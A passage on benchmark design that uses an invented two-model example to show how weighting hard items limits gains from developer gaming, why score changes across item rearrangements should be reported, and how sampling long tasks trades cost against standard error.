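With a 10% weight on hard items, models A and B from the invented benchmark would nearly tie. A solves 95% of the standard items and 25% of the hard ones, and B solves 92.5% and 50%, so their headline scores would be 88.0 and 88.25, with the difference on hard items visible beside them. If A's developer gamed all 15 of the hard items that A misses, A would gain 7.5 points, compared with 15 if all 100 items counted equally. The maker might choose a higher weight for a benchmark with well-tested items and strong protection against leaks.

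Moving items between sets can change a model's headline score even if the model stays the same. So when the maker changes the sets, it should score several existing models under both the old and new arrangements and publish both results. Otherwise readers could mistake a change in the test for progress or decline.

The cost depends mostly on the hard items. Running 20 tasks as long as MirrorCode's largest would cost about $52,000 per model, at $2,600 a run. Running a random sample of five would cost $13,000, but for a model that solves half of such tasks, the standard error of the hard score would rise from about 11 points to 22. The error this adds to the headline score would rise from 1.1 points to 2.2.
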